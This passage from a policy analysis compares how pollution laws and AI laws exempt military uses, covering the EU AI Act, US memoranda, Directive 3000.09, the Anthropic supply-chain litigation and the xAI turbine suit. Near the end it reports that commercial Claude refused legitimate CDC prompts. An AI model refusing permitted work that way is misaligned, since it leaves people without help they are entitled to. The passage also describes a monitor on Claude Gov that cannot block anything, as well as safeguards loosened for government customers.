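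By the end of September 2025, the services had converted 86% of their fire trucks and other non-tactical equipment, but only about 20% of roughly 1,000 facilities. Meeting the new deadline would have meant converting roughly 800 more facilities in a year, so the department probably needed another waiver in October 2026. *AFFF management enters new era after incineration pause lifted* (Reese, 2026) reported in July that bases still had millions of gallons of foam and contaminated rinse water to remove.

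The low figure for buildings shows that the waivers also covered delays unrelated to lost performance. Much of the remaining work on buildings involves funding, construction and disposal, since the services can install either fluorine-free foam or water. The department can reasonably say that a building needs working fire protection until its new system is ready. But the second waiver covered both buildings and vehicles, so the services had less pressure to finish the easier building conversions first.

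### Halon and truck engines

Halon 1301 is a gas that can put out a fuel fire inside a tank in about a quarter of a second without suffocating the crew. It also damages the ozone layer, and developed countries stopped making it at the start of 1994 under the Montreal Protocol, an international ozone treaty. The treaty did not ban the use of existing halon. The US military built up a reserve and kept halon in many aircraft and armored vehicles. Some newer aircraft, including the F-22, protect their engine bays with a substitute that weighs more and takes up more space.

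Civil airliners also kept using recycled halon in their engines and cargo holds, because substitutes had the same disadvantages for them as for military aircraft.

Tactical vehicles got a more lasting exemption. Diesel trucks sold in the United States since about 2010 generally clean their exhaust with filters and catalysts, which need fuel with no more than 15 parts per million of sulfur. American forces often run their vehicles on a jet fuel that can contain up to 3,000 parts per million, so that trucks and aircraft can share a supply. That much sulfur can damage the exhaust equipment, which also takes up space and adds heat that is hard to remove from an armored vehicle. EPA's engine exemption lets the military buy engines without this equipment. The military's ordinary cars and trucks at home can use commercial fuel and don't have these problems.

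### Which losses the military accepted

| Equipment | Performance problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Base fire trucks | More foam and a new technique needed | 86% of non-tactical equipment converted by September 2025 |
| Aircraft hangars | None, according to the Air Force's risk study | Services chose water or other systems for most of them |
| Army tactical firefighting equipment | Qualified foams do not work in some of it | AFFF kept under waivers and a later deadline |
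| Ships | New standard does not cover seawater | Excluded from the ban |
| Older aircraft and tanks with halon | Substitutes take up more weight and space | Halon kept, using existing stocks |
| Tactical-vehicle engines | Exhaust equipment needs low-sulfur fuel | Exempt, with no end date |

Whether the military had a workable substitute explains most of these results. It accepted a somewhat worse and more expensive foam when firefighters could compensate with training and larger quantities. It kept the old product where the new one would not work in the equipment, or where extra weight and heat would be hard to accommodate.

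Combat use also matters, but it is hard to separate from the lack of a substitute. Equipment for war must work despite bad fuel and salt water, far from a repair shop, so a civilian product is more likely to fail in those conditions. Military ownership alone did not earn the fire trucks an exemption, and a civilian operator with a similar technical problem could get similar treatment, as the airliners show.

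Deadlines made the biggest difference to what happened next. Congress set a date for the foam ban before any acceptable replacement existed, and six products had qualified by the end of September 2025. The ban probably hastened that work, though airports and other civilian users were also looking for a replacement. But Congress could postpone the date when the military fell behind. An international treaty ended new halon production for everyone, so the Pentagon could not get more time from Congress and had to ration its existing supply. The engine exemption has no deadline, so manufacturers have little reason to develop a clean engine that can run on the military's fuel.

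## How AI laws and policies treat defense uses

The pollution laws applied to the armed forces but let officials exempt them, whereas lawmakers have mostly left military uses out of AI laws. The European Union's AI Act excludes purely military systems. In the United States, the president and the Defense Department set the main rules for military AI and can rewrite them. A defense agency would therefore need waivers from few AI rules.

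### The EU AI Act and the word "exclusively"

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. A company that provides a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document its training data and show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the act's requirements. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

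Recital 24, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, gives two reasons for the exclusion. It says that public international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI used for lethal force or other military purposes, and that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, whose security agencies have their own rules and operational needs.

The recital also explains what happens when military and civilian uses mix. Suppose a company makes software that finds people in drone video:

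| What happens to the software | Is it within the act's scope? |
|---|---|
| The company sells it only to an army | No |
| The army lends it to a flood-rescue team | Yes, for the rescue work, and the rescue team must make sure it complies |
| The company sells it to an army and a police force | Yes, and the company must comply, but the army's own use stays outside |
| An army buys the company's civilian version | The civilian product is, but the army's use is not |

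The third case depends on the word "exclusively", so a company that supplies the police can't escape the act by adding a military customer. In the fourth case, the army may use the product "with or without modification". If the company had built in a safeguard to comply with the act, an army with the technical access could remove it, and the act still wouldn't cover the army's use.

### Military systems that move into civilian life

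The second case in the table worries critics most. Besliu (2026) interviewed people on both sides for *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that checking a system when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected the data and trained the model. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organization PAX added that the military may have trained the system on classified or biased data that would not meet civilian standards.

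Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify took a more favorable view, pointing out that even brief civilian use brings a system under the act and that defense procurement and certification standards are mandatory in practice. Both views have merit. A regulator can test a finished system's accuracy whatever its origin, but if the army keeps the training data secret, nobody outside can check whether the data was lawful or representative.

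Enforcement is also difficult. The EU's European Defence Fund pays for military AI research, including an €18 million project on AI that can work with little data. Besliu found that no EU institution has the authority to track the resulting systems after a project ends. A civilian regulator may therefore not know that a system it should inspect began as a military one.

### What EU courts might do

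The exclusion may be wider than the EU's Court of Justice will accept. The court has long interpreted security exceptions strictly. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that the national-security exception covers only what governments do themselves, and that EU law applies when a state requires private companies to do part of the work. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with this case law because the exclusion also covers private firms.

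That argument could fail because the 2020 case was about existing privacy rules for communications companies, whereas the AI Act is a new law that expressly leaves these activities out. Legislators don't have to regulate everything the treaties allow them to.

Courts may have more influence over what "national security" means. The Court of Justice defined it as protecting the essential functions of the state, including against terrorism. But police also fight terrorism as a matter of "public security", which the AI Act covers. The court said that threats to national security are unusually serious and either present or foreseeable, while risks to public security are general and permanent. A company selling surveillance software can hardly know in advance which kind of threat its customer will face. Civil society groups fear that governments will use this vagueness to exempt border control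 systems.

EU privacy law also limits the exclusion. For example, if a security agency's AI uses personal data that an internet provider first collected, data protection law can still apply even though the AI Act does not. According to Verfassungsblog, few companies are likely to find it profitable to build separate systems for security customers alone. If so, fewer systems would qualify as "exclusively" military.

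### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, adopted an international treaty on AI in 2024. The treaty treats defense and national security differently. It excludes defense without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." This exclusion doesn't include the AI Act's word "exclusively".

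A country "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. A government can choose to apply it to its intelligence agencies, but even if it does not, those agencies are still expected to respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law.

According to Verfassungsblog, the AI treaty's security exclusion is hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council's best-known treaty, has no such exclusion. That also limits the exclusion's effect in Europe, where countries bound by the human rights convention remain liable if their security agencies use AI to violate it.

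### Separate rules for US national security systems

In the United States, White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 governs civilian agencies' use of AI, but separate rules cover "national security systems." A 2014 information-security law defines these systems by what they do. They include computer systems used for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces, but not routine payroll or personnel systems. An AI program that searches satellite images for military targets would be a national security system, while one that sorts job applications for an Army office probably would not.

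In October 2024 President Biden issued the separate AI rules in National Security Memorandum 25 and an accompanying framework. The framework banned some uses of AI and set minimum practices for others, which it classed as "high-impact", according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC.

President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its guidance on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI. It orders a replacement policy and a classified annex by September 3, and says the policy should be consistent with the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". EPIC objects that the new memorandum has no equivalent of the old framework's bans and minimum practices.

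Under the memorandum's safety requirements, agencies must test their AI and make sure it is reliable and controllable. But the memorandum creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a discussion from the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz point out that the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for AI, rather than external regulators. This is a form of self-regulation, like that in the nuclear weapons complex.

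The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or degrade a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year, but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Waivers in the pollution laws let officials set aside a safety rule, but an agency may need this one to keep a supplier that insists on its own safeguards, as Anthropic did earlier in 2026.

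### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone must decide when and where to use the weapon, but a person doesn't have to approve each attack.

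Three senior officials must generally approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Before development, they check that the design keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends, that it accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and that there are plans for realistic tests. Before fielding, they check the test results and make sure that operators can switch the weapon's functions on and off.

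Much military AI doesn't need this review. The directive exempts weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. It also exempts some supervised defenses, such as a ship's system for shooting down incoming missiles. It does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities or software that is not part of a weapon. The directive would therefore not require senior approval for a language model that suggests targets for an officer to approve, or for an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's computer network on its own.

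The directive also accepts some risk in exchange for military performance. Developers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The definition adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The department can therefore reject some safety measures that would make a weapon less capable.

### "Urgent military need"

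The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define "urgent" or set a time limit. But the waiver covers only the senior review, so the directive's separate requirements for weapons testing and legal review still apply.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole that the department had kept from the 2012 version. The public can't tell how often officials have used the waiver. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review". This could mean either that no program had met the conditions for a review or that the department had waived the review for those that did. Low numbers of environmental waivers are hard to interpret for a similar reason.

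Section 1061 of the annual defense act of December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, now requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, but can include a classified annex.

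Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call this the third such step in three years. Congress had already asked for briefings on changes to the directive, and for yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves or deploys. *The NDAA* also points out that the department does not have to tell Congress if a waiver lasts longer than expected. Clean Air Act waivers, by contrast, have fixed time limits.

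### The January 2026 strategy

In its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, which makes speed the priority, the Department of War (2026) tells the military to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what its developers and operators want. An imperfectly aligned system might pursue an objective in a way that its commander never intended. The strategy gives no estimate of either risk and sets no limit on how much misalignment is acceptable.

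The strategy says officials must eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing, certification and permission to run software on military networks. It tells them to approach risk as if the country were at war, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The strategy does not require the Board to find that a waiver is urgently needed or to notify Congress, and it sets no time limit on waivers.

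Secretary Pete Hegseth defended this approach in a speech covered by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, saying that barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". That is a reasonable view of duplicate paperwork, because soldiers can die when a system they need is stuck in approval. It is less convincing for testing, which is how commanders learn whether a system works.

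The Board might also be able to waive parts of Directive 3000.09, since the directive is a department policy and not a statute. This could include the testing requirements, which the directive's own waiver clause does not allow the department to waive. Congress might not hear about such a waiver, because Section 1061 covers any waiver "under" the directive, and the department could argue that the Board's waiver was not issued under it.

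The strategy also changes what the department buys. The department wants suppliers to deliver new AI models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them for military use. Its contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", and it is to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Such constraints include a developer's rule against using its model in certain weapons, so under the strategy, such a safeguard is a reason not to buy the model.

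### Which rules the department cannot waive

The Board can waive only "non-statutory" requirements, so a safety rule is more secure if Congress writes it into law, as it did with the hazardous-waste rules for weapons plants.

The December 2025 defense act contains several such rules for AI. One requires the Pentagon to create a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses, covering testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. But the method isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. Under the 30-day target, the military may have replaced its models several times by then.

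To count as "major", a system must also have at least 500 users a year within the department. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer. The act lets the department set its own performance standards.

Another provision requires security standards for AI contractors to prevent problems such as tampering and theft. The department must weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI development. Congress thus wrote a version of the speed argument into the statute, but the statute, unlike the strategy, does not give speed priority in advance.

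Directive 3000.09 is under revision. Under the June memorandum, the Pentagon had to update it by September 3, 2026, and must review it every year. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for an update of the directive's definitions because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

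Congress is considering whether to write the directive's review into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft of the next defense act that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement that the Board could no longer waive. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and the department would have to record failures and near misses. However, the draft does not mention the directive's waiver for urgent need, so it is unclear whether that waiver would remain. The House committee's version would mostly leave the details to the Pentagon.

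The Senate draft would also forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is the reverse of a national-security exemption, because it restricts a military use of AI and has no civilian counterpart. It doesn't cover using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

Even a rule written into law needs people to apply it. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected, but Liang reports that the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

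### State laws and the June 2026 order

States have limited power over federal agencies, as Supreme Court rulings against Kentucky and Washington State showed, so state AI laws regulate the companies that develop AI models.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer with Pentagon contracts must still publish a safety plan, but the plan does not have to cover the dangers of what the Pentagon lawfully does with the model. The developer can also redact the plan to protect national security.

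New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also impose duties on large developers, not on the agencies that use their models. A developer usually trains one general model before knowing who all its customers will be, so a duty to assess that model could still affect the version the military buys.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on June 2, 2026. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes it as part of a more cautious approach after an initial period of deregulation. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the order sets up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Developers can formally decline to take part, so there is no binding rule from which defense work would need an exemption. The analysis nevertheless called the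 result a licensing system in practice.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI far more capable than humans. A defense exemption would matter more in a ban like this than in a reporting law, because an exempt military program could build the system that the ban prohibits.

### The texts by route

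The table sorts the main AI texts by the five routes out of a rule. None uses a security finding like the one in the Endangered Species Act. Most either exclude defense from the start or let the department that wants to use the system decide whether to exempt it.

| Text | Route | Who decides | Operative words or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Scope exclusion | Nobody, the exclusion is automatic | "Exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
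| Council of Europe convention, on defense | Scope exclusion | Nobody, the exclusion is automatic | "Matters relating to national defence" |
| Council of Europe convention, on national security | Optional scope exclusion | Each country | "Shall not be required to apply", but must respect international law |
| M-25-21, the US civilian agency rules | Scope exclusion | Nobody, it depends on what the system does | National security systems have separate rules |
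| June 2026 security memorandum | Self-regulation and some secrecy | President and agency heads | No right enforceable in court; classified annex |
| Directive 3000.09 | Self-regulation, with a waiver | Deputy Secretary of Defense | "Urgent military need"; Congress notified within 30 days |
| January 2026 AI strategy | Waiver | Barrier Removal Board | "Non-statutory requirements"; no time limit |
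| California's SB 53 | Scope exclusion and some secrecy | Nobody for the exclusion; the developer for redactions | "Lawful activity of the federal government" |
| June 2026 executive order | None needed | The developer | Voluntary framework |
| Senate draft, ban on AI nuclear launch decisions | None | Nobody | Not yet law |

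## What has happened when AI safeguards met defense demands

Two lawsuits from 2026 show how the US government responded when someone insisted on a restriction the Pentagon disliked. The first involves the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for two purposes. The Pentagon then excluded Claude from its systems. In the second, the civil rights group NAACP sued the AI company xAI over the gas turbines powering one of its data centers. The Justice Department tried to end that suit, partly because the military uses xAI's model, Grok.

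Anthropic's restrictions were terms in a contract, and the rules on the turbines come from the Clean Air Act, so neither case began with a safety rule that a government had imposed on an AI model.

### The two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, and most of the facts were undisputed. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. In July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. One of its agencies granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

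The terms for this work were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic relied on the contract alone to enforce the two bans. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use.

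In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company believed that AI had made possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

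The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. But many of the limits on autonomous weapons are in the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. An "all lawful uses" term would therefore have let the Pentagon decide for itself when Claude was reliable enough to select targets.

### The ultimatum and the designations

Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term.

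Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day the president ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

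Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page justification. He objected that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department more than the law did, and that the company had demanded an approval role in operations. He also warned that it could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. Finally, he complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned using Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

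The complaint about an approval role had some basis. By Michael's account, Anthropic offered in December to consider exceptions to its two bans, but the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to ask for one. A commander could reasonably object to calling a supplier during a mission.

The warning about disabling Claude was much weaker. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government later dropped this argument and instead cited the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

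### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can hear challenges under one of the two laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation under the other law, as well as the wider ban on contractors. The administration then removed the "supply chain risk" label and let government employees and contractors continue using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In April, the Washington court refused to pause the designation under the first law. It contrasted a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

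The two courts reached opposite results. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, but the law at issue, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public.

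On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied a 2018 supply chain security law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the court said the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

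The judges in the majority had raised this concern at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying that the model was "still unpredictable". That worry is reasonable for any large language model, but it is also close to Anthropic's own reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", which follows words such as "sabotage" in the statute, implied deception, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that the ruling turned a defense against foreign cyber espionage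 into a way to coerce suppliers.

Joel Thayer (2026), who supported the government in the Washington case, agreed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thought Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". The Pentagon could have avoided much of that uncertainty by buying from someone else, but Claude could still have reached it through contractors' products. The appeals court accepted that the Secretary could make a "clean break" instead of checking each contractor's use.

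The rulings conflict less on the law than their results suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The courts disagree mainly about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

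On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Since 2018, the full court had reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch in three major cases.

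For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Judge Lin's ruling lifted the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The government remained interested in the company's technology. Lin cited April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

### What other developers accepted

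Other developers' terms are much less well documented. Hegseth's remark on February 24 suggests that those developers had not asked for Anthropic's two exclusions. Companies that have signed contracts since the Pentagon's January strategy have presumably accepted its "any lawful use" term.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff that later leaked. Amodei runs a rival company, and Judge Lin did not have to decide whether his description was fair. If OpenAI accepted the broad contract term and relied on technical checks, it did roughly the opposite of Anthropic, which had contractual limits but no technical control over how the Pentagon used Claude.

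A company's terms do not necessarily reflect its employees' views. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also supported Anthropic, so the dispute was not simply between the military and Silicon Valley.

### The turbines at Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX, has a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 2. A gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, supplies it with power. The NAACP says the company installed the turbines there between August and December 2025 without air permits. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, gives the figures from its complaint. By April 2026 there were at least 27 turbines, able to generate at least 495 megawatts. They could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen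 oxides a year, which contribute to smog.

xAI had some reason to think it was complying. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told it that the turbines did not need permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. But each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The law firm also points out that EPA stated in a January 2026 rule that a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary.

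The NAACP filed a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act on April 14. It asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits, to require pollution controls and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed for good.

The department supported its request with a sworn Pentagon declaration that Grok's continued operation was "a matter of paramount national security". Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) quotes the declaration as saying that the Pentagon relies on a "Grok Gov Model" and that, during an operation called Epic Fury, Grok had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

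If this is accurate, Grok is important to current military operations. But the quoted passages don't show that the military's version runs on electricity from Southaven, or that xAI could not get power elsewhere. In a later filing, the Justice Department said the suit threatened the power supply for "Super Intelligence innovation", which sounds more like developing future models than running the one the military already has.

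### The claimed power to end the suit

The Clean Air Act lets the government join a citizen suit, and the Justice Department argued that the right to join includes a right to dismiss the suit. It relied partly on *Polansky*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about the government's power to dismiss whistleblowers' fraud suits. The NAACP answered that the fraud law is worded differently. The department also argued that the Constitution gives the executive branch control over the enforcement of federal law, so private groups cannot continue a suit that the government opposes.

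Neither argument depends on Grok's military value. If the department were right, it could end a citizen suit against a cement plant for reasons unrelated to defense. The Pentagon's declaration explains why the government wanted to end this suit, but it is not the legal basis for the power to do so.

The government apparently did not invoke any exemption in the Clean Air Act. The word "paramount" in the declaration resembles the act's "paramount interest" test, but that waiver could not cover xAI's plant because it is not a federal source. The hazardous-air clause can cover private plants, but the NAACP's case is mainly about permits. xAI would also have had trouble using that clause, which applies to stationary sources, while arguing that its turbines were mobile.

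The department was therefore seeking an exemption through non-enforcement, without the finding, time limit and report to Congress that usually come with a waiver. Greenberg Traurig also objects to calling this enforcement discretion. Officials usually exercise such discretion when deciding how to respond to a company that has broken a rule, but here neither EPA nor the state had required the permits.

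Judge Debra Brown had not ruled by early September, when the department asked her to either let it join the case or put the case on hold (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*). The department treated the delay as a refusal and appealed to the Fifth Circuit on September 18. xAI supported a pause and told the appeals court that the military relied on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict. The Fifth Circuit denied the pause (The Dispute Index, 2026, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*).

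On October 19, Brown held that the September appeal was premature, and that the head of EPA could join the case but not end it unilaterally. Four days later the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking her to declare that the suit could not continue over the government's objection. On October 30 she denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court. She also held that citizen suits are constitutional, because the plaintiffs seek a remedy for harm to themselves and do not exercise the government's power. That reasoning also weakens the department's constitutional argument.

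Neither ruling ordered xAI to stop the turbines or pay penalties. As far as is known, the Fifth Circuit has not decided whether the government can end the suit.

If the NAACP wins, Brown may still be able to consider the military's needs when she chooses a remedy. The Supreme Court allowed this in the Vieques case, where the Navy kept training while it applied for a permit. The government could ask her to let the turbines run for a time if the military depended on them, without claiming a power to end the case.

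### Limits on use, power supplies and capability

The table separates the restrictions at issue in the two cases, which are easily mistaken for capability penalties, from one that did affect what a model would do.

| Restriction | What it limits | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two contract bans | How the military may use Claude | The Pentagon excluded Claude, and the courts split |
| Air permits for xAI's turbines | The power supply of a data center | The government tried to end the suit, and the judge refused |
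| Refusals by commercial Claude | What the model will do when asked | Anthropic adapted the service for a government user |

Only the third is a capability penalty. A contractual ban does not change what the model can do, and the parties can lift it by signing a new contract. A commander may see little difference between a model that cannot do a task and one the military is not allowed to use for it. But if Anthropic was right that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, the ban removed little useful performance. The Pentagon also seems to have cared about more than performance, since it gave up a model its Secretary had praised.

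The permit rules are less like a capability penalty. If a court stopped the turbines, xAI would have less computing power until it found another source of electricity, which could delay a new model or slow the service. But Grok's answers would not get worse, and the problem would be an ordinary compliance cost, because xAI could solve it with money and time by installing pollution controls or buying electricity elsewhere.

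The best evidence on capability penalties comes from undisputed facts in the Anthropic case. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene in real time. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic had therefore reduced a safeguard for national security customers before the dispute began.

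An incident in 2025 shows why a government customer might want looser safeguards. Commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The court's account does not describe the prompts, but a safeguard against biological weapons could easily block a legitimate question about a dangerous disease. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work, and there is no sign in the record that the agency was unhappy with the result.

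In this incident, a safeguard made a model less useful to a government customer, and the developer removed the obstacle by agreement. The agency is civilian, so the incident is not direct evidence about defense. No law required the safeguard, so no waiver was needed and there is no public record of one. The public might not have learned of such changes if Anthropic had not gone to court.

It is harder to say how much less the government versions refuse. Judge Lin's account implies that Claude Gov would have answered prompts that commercial Claude refused, but it gives no refusal rates. The published parts of the Pentagon's declaration confirm that a Grok Gov Model exists but don't explain how it differs from the public version.

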